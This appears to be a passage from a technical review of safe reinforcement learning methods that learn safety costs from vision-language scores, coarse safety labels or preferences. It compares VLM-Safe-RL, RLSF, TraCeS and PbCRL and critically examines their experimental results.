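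The wording of the descriptions had little effect on the direction of these results. On Hard, two other sets of descriptions gave catastrophe rates of 22.2% and 20.4%. One of these sets had just one generic sentence each for safe and unsafe driving. On Easy, both sets also did worse than PPO-Lagrangian.

### The scores before a collision

The simulator assigns a cost only on contact, so a safety signal that could warn of a collision beforehand would be useful. Tetteh and Fleming tested for such a warning in FormulaOne, a simulated racing task with barriers on the track. They took 180 episodes from each of two policies and checked whether CLIP's scores differed on steps with a collision 1 to 40 steps ahead. They measured the probability that a step followed by a collision scores higher than one that isn't, where 0.5 is chance.

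This probability was between 0.199 and 0.452 for the bad-driving score, so the score tended to be lower before a collision, when it should have been higher. Its correlation with the simulator's cost was also almost the same whether the cost was measured ten steps earlier or twenty steps later. A score that gave advance warning would correlate most strongly with the cost some steps later.

The score also barely changed, averaging 0.626 over about 180,000 steps with a standard deviation of 0.0065. CLIP's similarity score between the frame and descriptions of bad driving was almost the same whatever the car was doing.

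The good-driving score fell before collisions, as it should if it anticipates them. Tetteh and Fleming nevertheless conclude that no score gives the expected warning, because none rises before contact. After they standardised the scores within each episode, the probability for the good-driving score was between 0.322 and 0.465, so in the best case a lower score picked out the step before a collision 68% of the time. However, the bad-driving score fell too. Frames shortly before a collision may resemble every description of driving less, perhaps because a barrier fills more of the picture. The fall in the good-driving score is therefore weak evidence of anticipation at most, and nobody measured it in MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred.

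In some of the racing runs, the gate also gave more weight to collisions than to ordinary driving. Tetteh and Fleming set its centre m₀ in those runs to the median margin in frames from a random policy, so that typical frames would get little weight. But the gate opens for unusually low margins just as it does for unusually high ones, and frames with a collision in progress have unusually low margins. On the second-hardest track, the median margin was 0.0115 during contact and 0.0225 otherwise. With the fitted values of s = 143 and m₀ = 0.0223, κ is 0.65 at the contact median and about 0.01 at the other, so the bonus for good driving is dozens of times larger in a typical collision frame than in a typical frame without one. The MetaDrive runs avoided this by keeping m₀ at 0, but their gate was nearly always open, with a median κ of 0.90 to 0.98 in sampled frames from Hard.

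### Why averaging removes the warning

Even a perfect collision predictor could not have given a warning through the λ update, which uses only the average danger score. The average contains no information about when the danger appeared or which action led to it. If the score jumped 20 steps before every collision in one epoch and 20 steps after in another, the averages would be identical and λ would change by the same amount. Raising λ also makes cost weigh more everywhere, so it can't make the policy brake earlier only at a particular corner.

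The term was also far too small to matter. In the racing runs, c̄ averaged 0.624, so the CLIP term added 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5), or about 0.001, to g. The other part of g, the gap between average cost and the budget, was typically about 15 in magnitude. Adding the CLIP term was equivalent to lowering the budget from 25 to 24.999. Even the highest possible score of 1 would have lowered it by only 0.005. Tetteh and Fleming recalculated λ from the logs of 189 runs with the CLIP term removed, and it never changed by more than 0.00036.

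Making η₂ larger wouldn't help much, because the score is nearly constant. With η₂ = 8, the term would lower the budget by about 1, but the designer could get the same effect by setting the budget to 24 and leaving CLIP out.

The cost critic has to receive the score at each step to preserve timing, as in the method of Lou and colleagues. CLIP's raw score is unsuitable because 0.626 per step adds up to 626 over a 1,000-step episode, far over a budget of 25 however well the car drives. The score would need a threshold, or some labelled frames to set its level and scale. An ordinary cost critic already gives some warning of a collision, since it learns which states tend to come before one.

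Since the simulator's cost was unchanged and the effect on λ was negligible, the difference on Hard most likely comes from the bonus in the reward rather than from the constraint. It's unclear whether CLIP's judgement of the frames contributed. If the good-driving score is as nearly constant as the bad-driving one, the bonus is about 0.06 per step for almost any behaviour. A constant bonus drops out of the advantages when every episode has the same length, but MetaDrive episodes can end before the 1,000-step limit, so the bonus would favour policies that make episodes last longer. A control that replaced CLIP's score with a constant of the same size would test whether this explains the difference.

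### Low cost through inactivity

On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return (total reward) below 20, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Most of them came from two of the ten runs. Tetteh and Fleming take this as a sign that some policies had become less active, which may explain part of the improvement, since a car that doesn't move rarely hits anything.

By a rough calculation, inactivity could account for about half of the improvement. An episode with no cost can't be catastrophic, so all the catastrophes happened in the remaining episodes. Among those, the catastrophe rate was 27.2% with CLIP and 33.3% without it, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 12 across all episodes.

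The simulator's reward doesn't show whether the driving improved either. Average return on Hard rose from −653 to −468, but across all the MetaDrive runs, average return and average cost had a correlation of −0.995, so return added little information beyond cost. A parked car with a return near zero would beat both averages. To tell careful driving from parking, an evaluation needs a separate measure of progress, such as distance covered or the share of routes completed.

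Cost can be misleading without such a measure, as the racing task shows. The route has seven stages, and no policy completed any of them in 1,000 evaluation episodes. Across six training methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, mostly because the two methods that drove furthest also had the highest costs. Unconstrained PPO covered 5.7 distance units at an average cost of 342, while VLM-Safe-RL covered 2.3 at an average cost of 16. Cost alone makes VLM-Safe-RL look about twenty times safer, even though neither policy could complete a stage.

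Putting the safety score in the reward made this problem harder to notice. At the end of training, VLM-Safe-RL's logged return on the racing task was 31.8, but in evaluation without the bonus it was 0.06. Completing a single stage is worth 10. Almost all of the logged return came from the CLIP bonus, which the policy collected while barely moving. Logging the bonus separately from the task reward would have made the problem obvious during training.

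### An earlier version that claimed anticipation

Three months before, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, had presented VLM-Safe-RL as a way to make constrained reinforcement learning anticipate collisions. The June paper has the same authors and framework and many of the same racing runs, so it is in effect an earlier draft of the September one. The main conclusion changed completely, and so did the MetaDrive results:

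| Catastrophic episodes | June, PPO-Lagrangian | June, with CLIP | September, PPO-Lagrangian | September, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

In June, the main evidence for a safety benefit was the 15-point drop on Medium (95% interval −26 to −5), but it had disappeared by September. The September evaluation used 50 episodes per run instead of 20, kept the traffic fixed, and started a new simulator for each episode because earlier episodes in the same simulator could affect later ones. It also used different trained policies and more runs on Hard, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered most.

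The June paper also described its test roads as unseen, but they were in the training pool. MetaDrive chooses a road by dividing the seed by the number of available roads and taking the remainder, so with the default of 100 roads, test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 gave roads 0 to 19. Tetteh and Fleming noticed this and increased the pool to 10,000 roads, but the remainders were the same, so the seeds still gave roads 0 to 19. In September they described the results as performance on the training pool and noted that they had no record of which roads the policies had driven.

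The June paper supported its claim of anticipation with two plots. One showed a single episode in which the danger score rose before a collision, and the other showed λ rising faster with the CLIP term than without it. The September tests on 360 episodes and the recalculation of λ contradict both. In the June appendix, a test of the CLIP term's effect on cost had already given a p-value of 0.50, which is no evidence of an effect. The June paper also treated a logged return of about 40 on the racing task as real progress.

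Under the September evaluation, the benefit on MetaDrive appears on Hard and not on Medium. The June explanation was plausible but predicts the opposite, because merging cars on Medium are visible for several frames before a collision, which gives CLIP time to detect them, while junctions on Hard hide other cars until it's too late.

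## RLSF and TraCeS, which learn step-by-step costs from coarse labels

VLM-Safe-RL had a score for every frame but lost the timing of danger by averaging the scores. Human labels usually don't include the timing at all. Someone who watches a minute of driving can easily say whether it was dangerous, but picking out the dangerous moments among hundreds of control steps takes much longer. PPO-Lagrangian needs step-level costs because its cost critic uses the steps where cost appears to learn which situations lead to harm. Working out how much each step contributed to an overall label is called credit assignment.

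RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback) and TraCeS (trajectory-based constraint estimation for safety) both learn a cost for each step from coarse labels, but the labels mean different things. In RLSF, a stretch of behaviour is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. In TraCeS, an episode is unacceptable if its total harm exceeds an unspecified limit. This difference explains much of why their results differ.

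### Why the obvious loss fails on long segments

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, introduced RLSF. An evaluator watches an episode, and the program divides it into segments of k steps for the evaluator to label safe or unsafe. Let p be the cost model's probability that a given action in a given state is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the model's probability for the whole segment is a product:

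P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which minimises −log P for safe segments and −log(1 − P) for unsafe ones. But P is a product of per-step probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as segments get longer. A model that gives every step a 99% chance of being safe gives a 100-step segment only a 37% chance, and a 500-step segment less than 1%. An untrained network that gives every step 50% puts the 500-step segment at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. If the segment is labelled "unsafe", this prediction is already nearly perfect, so the loss has almost no gradient and the network learns almost nothing about which steps were unsafe. Chirra and colleagues measured the gradients of this loss with whole-episode labels and found that they either vanished or exploded.

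Their solution is to replace 1 − P, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with the probability that every step is unsafe:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k).

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per step, and so is the logarithm of P. The new loss, which they call a surrogate, is therefore

L = −Σ log p (over steps in safe segments) − Σ log(1 − p) (over steps in unsafe segments).

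Each step gets its segment's label, so training the cost model becomes binary classification. This surrogate loss is an upper bound on the original loss because the probability that all steps are unsafe can't exceed the probability that at least one is.

The surrogate can be a loose bound, though. Take an unsafe segment of two steps, where the model correctly assigns the first a 0.9 probability of being safe and the second a 0.1 probability. The original loss is −log(1 − 0.09), or 0.09. The surrogate is −log(0.1 × 0.9), or 2.41. So the surrogate penalises the model heavily for rating the first step as probably safe, and only the safe segments in the data counteract this.

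### Majority voting and its bias

Suppose a particular state and action appear d_g times in safe segments and d_b times in unsafe ones. Their part of the loss is −d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives d_g/p = d_b/(1 − p), and so

p = d_g / (d_g + d_b).

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise, a majority vote among the segments that contain the state. A harmless state that appears in 30 unsafe segments and 20 safe ones gets p = 20/50 = 0.4, so the model marks it unsafe.

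If the labels are correct, an unsafe state can't occur in any safe segment, so a single appearance in one would prove the state harmless. This state has 20 such appearances, but the majority vote still classes it as unsafe. The advantage of using a majority vote is that one mistaken label can't cause a dangerous state to be classed as safe.

The vote causes the most trouble when one label covers an entire episode and most episodes are unsafe. If every episode begins in the same state with the same action, that pair gets the label of every episode. When more than half the labelled episodes are unsafe, the model marks the pair unsafe, although nothing has happened yet. Chirra and colleagues had an extreme case in their driving tasks, where the untrained policy was so dangerous that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe, so they used labels for single steps.

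The only possible errors are harmless steps misclassified as unsafe. A truly unsafe step makes its segment unsafe, so it never appears in a safe one. Its d_g and p are both zero, and its predicted cost is correctly 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that predicted cost exceeds true cost by exactly the expected number of visits, discounted like the costs, to misclassified harmless steps. Any policy that meets the budget in predicted cost therefore also meets it in true cost.

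A designer would want this kind of guarantee from a learned cost because missed violations are the errors a policy can exploit. The guarantee holds under three assumptions, all of which are doubtful in practice.

The proof's first requirement is that the labelled data contain every state and action. In a task with continuous positions and speeds, practically every state is new, so the cost model has to generalise. RLSF reduces this problem by requesting labels for episodes that reach unfamiliar states. It converts each state to a short binary code that similar states share, counts how often each code has occurred in the labelled data, and sends an episode to the evaluator if it contains enough states with a count of zero. Queries become rarer as the policy changes less. In one comparison, this rule produced better policies with about 1,950 queries than random selection or selection by the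 model's uncertainty did with 2,000 each.

The proof also requires correct labels, but the majority vote can tolerate random errors. If the evaluator mislabels 20% of segments at random, an unsafe state appears in segments marked unsafe 80% of the time instead of always. The figure for the harmless state in the example falls from 60% to 56%. Both stay above one half, and with enough data they would do so at any random error rate below 50%. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If an evaluator overlooks the same kind of hazard in 30 of 50 segments, and nothing else in those segments is unsafe, p is 0.6 and the model marks the hazard safe, so the constraint no longer stops the policy from seeking it out.

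The formula for p also assumes a perfectly fitted model with a separate value for every state and action. A neural network gives similar states similar values, so it can treat a small obstacle like the safe space around it and predict too little cost. So although RLSF tends to overstate costs, a trained network isn't guaranteed never to understate them.

When the model overestimates cost, false alarms use up the budget. A designer who knew the size of this bias could raise the budget by the same amount. Chirra and colleagues tried several increases on a task where the bias was large, and larger increases gave better performance. But nobody can calculate the bias without the true cost, and raising the budget by more than the bias breaks the guarantee.

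### How RLSF performed

The experiments covered 11 benchmark tasks and three simulated driving scenarios: a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking into oncoming traffic. A script with access to the true cost served as the evaluator. The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, for ten of the benchmarks. The first six have a budget of zero, and their violation figures are the share of steps that broke the rule. The violation figures for the other four are the average cost per episode.

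| Task | One label per | Return, true cost | Return, RLSF | Violations, true cost | Violations, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | episode | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.40% | 1.90% |
| Car Circle | episode | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Blocked Swimmer | episode | 22.6 | 16.1 | 3.91% | 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | episode | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Hopper | episode | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.19% | 0.29% |
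| Walker2d | episode | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal | step | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 (budget 40) | 35.1 |
| Car Goal | step | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 (budget 40) | 41.3 |
| Point Push | step | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 (budget 35) | 30.5 |
| Car Push | step | 3.1 | 1.5 | 20.5 (budget 35) | 27.7 |

With one label for every 500 or 1,000 steps, RLSF kept violations below 2% and earned 65% to 94% of the return achieved by training on the true cost. The real gap in return is probably smaller, because the true-cost figures come from the best of several runs, while the RLSF figures are averages over six. On Point Circle, the evaluator labelled about 890 episodes.

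However, the rules in these six tasks are simple limits on position or speed, and a policy that breaks one tends to do so for many steps in a row. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. Longer segments led to a much larger overestimate of cost on Point Goal and a significant drop in performance, so Chirra and colleagues used one-step segments for all the Goal and Push tasks, as they did for driving. Each label then applies to a single step, which leaves no credit to assign within a segment. Point Goal required 7.9 million separate labels, for about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, which a script can supply but a human could not.

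One baseline, SIM, sorts episodes into good and bad using reward and safety together, and trains the policy to imitate the good ones. Chirra and colleagues suspected that combining the two would hurt when the cost is unknown, so they built a variant, SDM, that sorts by safety alone and adds the result to the reward as a separate term. SDM did no better overall. It broke the rule on 59% of steps on HalfCheetah and 93% on Blocked Swimmer, compared with 0% and 13% for SIM. Both baselines received a label for every episode, several times as many labels as RLSF received. Separating safety from reward seems to help little if the method still doesn't identify which steps were harmful.

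### Training a different robot on a frozen cost model

RLSF retrains its cost model throughout policy training, but in one experiment Chirra and colleagues froze it. They used cost models learned while training Point, a simple simulated robot, to train Doggo, a four-legged one, from scratch with no new labels.

The transfer depends on the cost model's inputs. Both robots sense goals, boundaries and obstacles with the same simulated range sensors, but their acceleration and velocity readings describe different bodies. The researchers therefore left these readings out, so that the model predicted danger from the surroundings alone. They then compared the result with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, using three runs of each.

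| Task for Doggo | Return, true cost | Return, transferred cost | Violations, true cost | Violations, transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (budget 40) | 1.45 | 1.20 | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo was at least as safe when trained with the transferred cost model as with the true cost, but its return was 26% lower on Circle and 17% lower on Goal. With three runs, the difference in return on Goal is within the noise. On Circle, Doggo had fewer violations and a lower return, as one would expect if the cost model, which was trained on whole-episode labels, flagged some safe steps as unsafe.

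Ray and his co-authors conjectured in 2019 that a learned cost would transfer between tasks. This experiment supports a narrower claim, that a learned cost can transfer between robots when the task and hazards stay the same. That is still useful, because labels are the main expense and a designer could collect them on a robot that is cheap to run. The frozen model also had unusually good training data, which came from the whole of Point's training and so covered both unsafe early policies and safer late ones. Many frozen cost models are trained on data from a single starting policy.

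This was a weak test of the cost model, however, because Doggo hardly learned the Goal task even with the true cost. Its return was about 1, compared with about 25 for Point. A policy that weak is unlikely to reach the states where a frozen cost model is wrong. Repeating the experiment with a robot that can do the task well would be much more informative. A rule about speed would also need a different approach, since the model would have to use the readings about the robot's body.

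### TraCeS and a tolerance that nobody specifies

RLSF needs a numerical budget, but *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) argues that people often can't supply one. For example, a driver may have to leave the lane to avoid a pothole, and the acceptable time outside it depends on speed, traffic and weather. But people can still say whether a particular drive stayed within acceptable bounds.

TraCeS therefore learns the tolerance from the labels too. Its cost model processes an episode step by step and estimates the probability that the episode is still acceptable. This estimate is the product of one factor per step, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimates after four successive steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.39. The factors are then 0.98, 0.99, 0.41 and 0.98, so the third step accounts for most of the drop. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, which gives 0.02, 0.01,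 0.89 and 0.03. Before rounding, these add up to 0.94, which is −log 0.39, so the total cost of an episode is minus the logarithm of its estimated probability of being acceptable.

RLSF replaces this kind of product with a surrogate, but TraCeS fits it directly by maximum likelihood. Three features make this workable. First, the network outputs the logarithm of each factor, so it can easily express a cost as small as 0.0001. Costs must be about that small for the total over a 1,000-step episode to stay near zero. Second, a lower limit of −7 on each logarithm keeps any single step from dominating the product. Third, in the main experiments the episode so far is labeled every 20 steps, or every 5 in shorter tasks, rather than once at the end.

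Because each factor is at most 1, the estimate can fall but never rise, which assumes that violations can't be undone. This holds whenever harm accumulates and the tolerance is a limit on the total. It fails for a limit on an average, such as the torque limit in the RCPO experiments, where a robot can exceed the limit early and come back under it by the end. Where the assumption holds, it makes labelling easier. If an episode is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, it stays unacceptable at every later step, so the evaluator only has to identify the 20-step window in which it went wrong.

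The cost model also needs a memory, because the same action may be fine early on and unacceptable once the tolerance is nearly used up. TraCeS gives this memory to the policy and the cost critic as an extra input, but not to the reward critic, so no information about past harm enters the estimate of future reward.

### A constraint on the share of acceptable episodes

Instead of a budget for harm, the designer chooses d, the share of episodes that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 0.9. A standard CMDP limits an expected sum, whereas this constraint concerns an expected product, so they replace it with a stricter one that has the right form. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. It is therefore enough to require that

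average total cost per episode ≤ −log d,

which is 0.105 for d = 0.9. PPO-Lagrangian can use this cost and this budget without any changes.

The replacement is much stricter than the 90% target when the cost model is confident. Suppose it gives 95 of 100 episodes a probability of 1 and the other five a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 0.95, which meets the target. But each of the five has a cost of 4.6, so the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget. At that level of confidence, only about 2% of episodes can be unacceptable, and a more confident model would allow fewer.

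Some strictness may be necessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) tested a forerunner of TraCeS with both versions of the constraint in the update for λ. With the direct version, λ stayed too low and the policies missed the 90% target on every robot task, whereas training with the logarithmic version converged to safe policies. The extra strictness also helps explain why TraCeS is fairly insensitive to d. Across four tasks, d values of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8 produced similar average costs, while 0.5 produced clearly higher ones.

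Since the budget is in units of probability, TraCeS partly avoids the calibration problem of models trained on comparisons. Adding a constant to every cost would change the predicted probabilities and fit the labels worse. But the designer gives up control over severity. Once an episode is unacceptable, its predicted probability of being acceptable is near zero, so further harm adds almost no cost. With a tolerance of 25 violations, the 26th adds a large cost and the 200th adds almost none. Two policies with 5% unacceptable episodes are equivalent under this constraint, even if one goes slightly over the limit in those episodes and the other goes far over it. RLSF counts every unsafe step, so it would distinguish them.

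### TraCeS on twelve tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which robots run or circle under limits on speed or position. The hidden tolerance was 25 violations per episode. They trained the cost model on existing labelled data, then kept retraining it on new episodes during policy training, choosing those whose predicted cost was most uncertain relative to its size.

The policies trained with TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the cost and the limit, exceeded 25 on five tasks. A simpler method without memory, which learns a cost for each step and a threshold, exceeded it on seven. With only 1,000 labelled episodes, TraCeS still stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks, though it earned less reward on most of them. When the researchers raised the hidden tolerance to 50 on four tasks, the policies learned the new limit from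 the labels alone, and their average costs rose to between 39 and 50.

These are averages, but the constraint is on the share of acceptable episodes, which the results don't include. On Walker2d the average cost was 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9 across runs. That is compatible with 90% acceptable episodes only if most of them end just below the limit. A policy whose memory tracks the remaining tolerance could learn to do that, but the averages don't show whether it did.

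RLSF's code supports eight of the tasks:

| Task | Reward, RLSF | Reward, TraCeS | Cost, RLSF | Cost, TraCeS | Labelled episodes, RLSF | Labelled episodes, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 1.6 | 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| Point Circle 2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 2.6 | 19.8 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| Car Circle 1 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 33.8 | 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Car Circle 2 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 7,601 | 4,341 |
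| Ant | 2,221 | 2,885 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,469 | 2,373 | 0.5 | 22.4 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,578 | 1,611 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 | 2,211 | 0.3 | 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks and needed fewer labelled episodes on six. RLSF used less than a quarter of the budget on five tasks. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF's policies were far safer than TraCeS's and earned more reward, although RLSF had nearly three times as many labelled episodes on Walker2d. On the two Point Circle tasks, the two methods had similar numbers of labels and earned about the same reward.

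The comparison may also be unfair to RLSF. Low and colleagues apparently gave it the same labels as TraCeS, which indicate whether the total so far is above the tolerance. RLSF is designed for labels that indicate whether a segment contains an unsafe step. With cumulative labels, the first 25 violations of an episode are labeled "safe", and every harmless step after the tolerance runs out is labeled "unsafe". The proof that RLSF only overstates cost doesn't apply to such data. RLSF was given the limit of 25, which was hidden from TraCeS, but the kind of labels it was designed for would have made a better test.

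The cost model predicted the highest costs in roughly the right part of the episode, around the moment when the total passed 25. This is less remarkable than it would be with one label per episode, because the checkpoint labels already narrow that moment down to 20 steps or fewer. Locating the moment also isn't quite the same as finding the cause, since all the earlier violations contributed equally to the total. The cost critic has to learn that using up tolerance early makes a later breach more likely.

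TraCeS did noticeably worse with a single label at the end of each episode. With 5,000 labelled episodes, the average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. So TraCeS can learn from one label per episode on some tasks, but its strong results depend on labels that show roughly when an episode went wrong.

### Noisy verdicts

To simulate the mistakes in human labels, Low and colleagues flipped each label, both initial and new, with a fixed probability. They used 1,000 labelled episodes per run.

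| | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: cost | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Ant: reward | 2,522 | 2,607 | 2,293 | 2,346 |
| Hopper: cost | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Hopper: reward | 1,426 | 1,344 | 1,373 | 1,310 |
| AntRun: cost | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| AntRun: reward | 494 | 469 | 364 | 310 |
| CarRun: cost | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |
| CarRun: reward | 566 | 544 | 532 | 457 |

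Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise and becomes more cautious as noise increases. The AntRun and CarRun results fit that conclusion well with up to 10% of labels wrong, but Hopper exceeded the cost limit at only 5%, and three of the four tasks exceeded it at 20%. Costs also varied much more between runs. On CarRun, their standard deviation rose from 4.8 to 35.7, so some policies must have had costs far above the average of 27.4.

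The form of the constraint probably explains part of this. A cost model that perfectly fits noisy labels predicts the label rather than the truth. With 20% of the labels flipped, it should give a harmless episode a probability of 0.8, because that is how often such an episode is labeled "acceptable". The predicted cost is then −log 0.8, or 0.22, which exceeds the budget of 0.105. No policy can meet the constraint, so λ keeps rising and reward counts for steadily less. With 10% flipped, a harmless episode uses the whole budget.

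Noise also shrinks the cost difference between unacceptable and harmless episodes. An unacceptable episode now has a probability of 0.2 instead of nearly 0, and its cost of 1.6 is only 1.4 more than that of a harmless one. With clean labels, the difference could easily be 5 or more. A designer could estimate the error rate from a small set of episodes with several independent labels each, then lower d to match. That would correct the budget but not restore the cost difference. The majority vote in RLSF should cope better with random errors, at least when there is plenty of data, but Chirra and colleagues did not test this and name noisy human feedback as a limitation.

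Real people also make mistakes that aren't random, so Low and colleagues ran a small study in which a human annotator labelled whether the HalfCheetah robot kept from falling over for 150 steps. Each method was trained three times, with 100 labelled episodes each time. The annotator then judged ten new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed up in 67% of episodes with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simpler method that learns a threshold.

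That amounts to 20, 15 and 10 successes out of 30. TraCeS's lead of five episodes over RLSF could easily be due to chance, and its robot still fell a third of the time, when the target was 90% success. The researchers also turned off the task reward, so the policy had no incentive to break the rule. The study shows that TraCeS can learn something from a hundred human verdicts, but it didn't test whether training on them could restrain a policy that gains reward by causing harm.

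### Updating the cost model during training

RLSF and TraCeS both keep updating the cost model while the policy trains. RLSF retrains it after every round of data collection, and TraCeS does so whenever at least 20 new labelled episodes have accumulated. Both train it on old labels as well as new ones. Continued updates help because a policy that finds a violation the cost model misses will produce more examples of it, which the evaluator can then label.

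Constantly updating the cost model tends to correct missed dangers but not false alarms. If the model wrongly marks a region as dangerous, the policy stays away and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is partly why RLSF became too cautious when they kept only the labels from about the last two rounds. They also suggest that the model forgot what it had learned from the discarded labels.

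Collecting labels during policy training also makes a good starting model less important. When TraCeS started with an untrained cost model on four tasks, the final policies still averaged below 25 violations, with 2% to 18% less reward than in the main experiments. Low and Kumar's forerunner to TraCeS trained its cost model before the constrained policy. It used about 400,000 labelled episodes per task, generated by an unconstrained agent as it learned, and the cost model classified 97–99% of episodes correctly. TraCeS labelled at most about 9,000 episodes per task during policy training. The tasks and algorithms differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the cost model, but it suggests that a cost model needs a great many labels at the start if none can be added later.

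Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, consider a fixed set of recorded episodes for which no more labels can be collected. A supervisor stopped each unsafe episode at the first violation. They train a network to predict, from the steps so far, whether an episode will end in a violation, and the cost of each step is the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7, that step's cost is 0.5. A correction at the last step makes the total exactly 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one, so spreading the cost over the steps doesn't inflate the total, whereas inheriting labels in RLSF does. *SafeMIL* (2025), which also uses recorded data, compares groups of episode fragments instead of judging single episodes. It only requires a group from bad episodes to have a higher average cost than a group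 from unlabelled ones, which can be true even when some of the fragments are harmless.

In simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, Gelo and colleagues report roughly five times fewer violations without a significant loss of return. On the highway task, flipping a fifth of the labels or moving the stopping point by up to 15 steps hurt their method less than it hurt two simpler methods that use the same labels. But for every method, they trained policies at five budgets and evaluated the one with the fewest violations, and choosing that policy requires safety tests of the finished policies. They also note that the inferred costs are statistical rather than causal. A step in heavy traffic gets a high cost because episodes with heavy traffic often end badly, even if the driver did nothing wrong.

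## Learning a constraint from preferences, with the cost model frozen or updated

Li and colleagues tested the effect of freezing a cost model more directly than the TraCeS experiments did. Their method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), trains a cost model on comparisons between episodes before the policy starts learning, and they ran it both with that model frozen and with occasional updates. They also tried to explain why a policy can exceed its cost budget even when the cost model ranks episodes correctly.

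In PbCRL, an evaluator compares two episodes, picks the safer one, and labels each as safe or unsafe. An episode is safe if its total cost is within a limit that is never given to the policy optimiser. The cost model scores each step, and an episode's score is the discounted sum of its step scores. As in Safe RLHF, the labels set the boundary between safe and unsafe at a score of zero, so the policy is constrained to keep its average score at or below zero.

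### How correct labels can hide a high average cost

Suppose the limit is 20 and a policy has nine episodes with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 150. The average cost is 24, which is above the limit. A cost model fitted to the labels might score the nine good episodes at −2 and the bad one at 4. These scores have the right order and the right signs, but their average is −1.4, so the constraint looks satisfied and λ falls.

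The average would reach zero only if the bad episode scored 18. Training barely pushes the score toward 18, because the loss on an unsafe episode is already down to 0.018 at a score of 4. The labels also don't record how much the bad episode cost. If it had cost 30 instead of 150, the evaluator would have given the same labels, but the true average would have been 12, well within the limit.

Li and colleagues argue that real costs often have this long upper tail because one accident leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to stay in a dangerous position for a while. A Bradley–Terry fit tends to flatten the tail and produce a roughly symmetric spread of scores. In their example of 5,000 episodes of Goal, a navigation task, the average true cost was above the limit, but the average score from a standard preference model was below it.

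### The dead zone and the variance term

PbCRL keeps the ranking loss and the loss for safe episodes, but changes the loss for an unsafe episode with score C from −log σ(C) to

−log σ(C − δ), with δ > 0.

An unsafe episode now has to score well above zero before its loss becomes small. Li and colleagues call the region between 0 and δ a dead zone, and set δ to 1 when they first train the model.

The paper proves that, from the same starting point, the new loss always gives an unsafe episode a higher score than the old one. More episodes therefore exceed any given positive score, which the paper calls a heavier tail. But the same would be true if every unsafe score rose by an equal amount, and a long tail requires the worst episodes to rise most. The dead zone strengthens the upward push more for mild violations than for severe ones, by 0.24 at a score of 0.5 and by 0.03 at a score of 4.

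The dead zone therefore acts more like a safety margin than a reconstruction of the tail. The ordinary loss gives a kind of episode a positive score if evaluators mark it unsafe more than half the time. With δ = 1, that cut-off drops to about 41%. The margin matters most when many episodes are near the limit. If 40% of episodes are unsafe and each scores 1 higher, the average rises by 0.4. In the example with one disastrous episode in ten, it rises by only 0.1, from −1.4 to −1.3.

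PbCRL also adds a term that rewards the cost model for spreading out its scores:

−ζ Var(C) / H,

where Var(C) is the variance of the scores in a batch, H is the entropy of the preference labels, and ζ is a small weight. Li and colleagues treat H as a measure of noise. But it mostly measures how evenly the labels divide between the first and second episode of each pair, which says little about whether they are correct. The reason for the variance term is that nearly equal scores give the policy little direction. Their supporting proof shows that more variance raises an upper bound on the size of the policy gradient, which allows a larger gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

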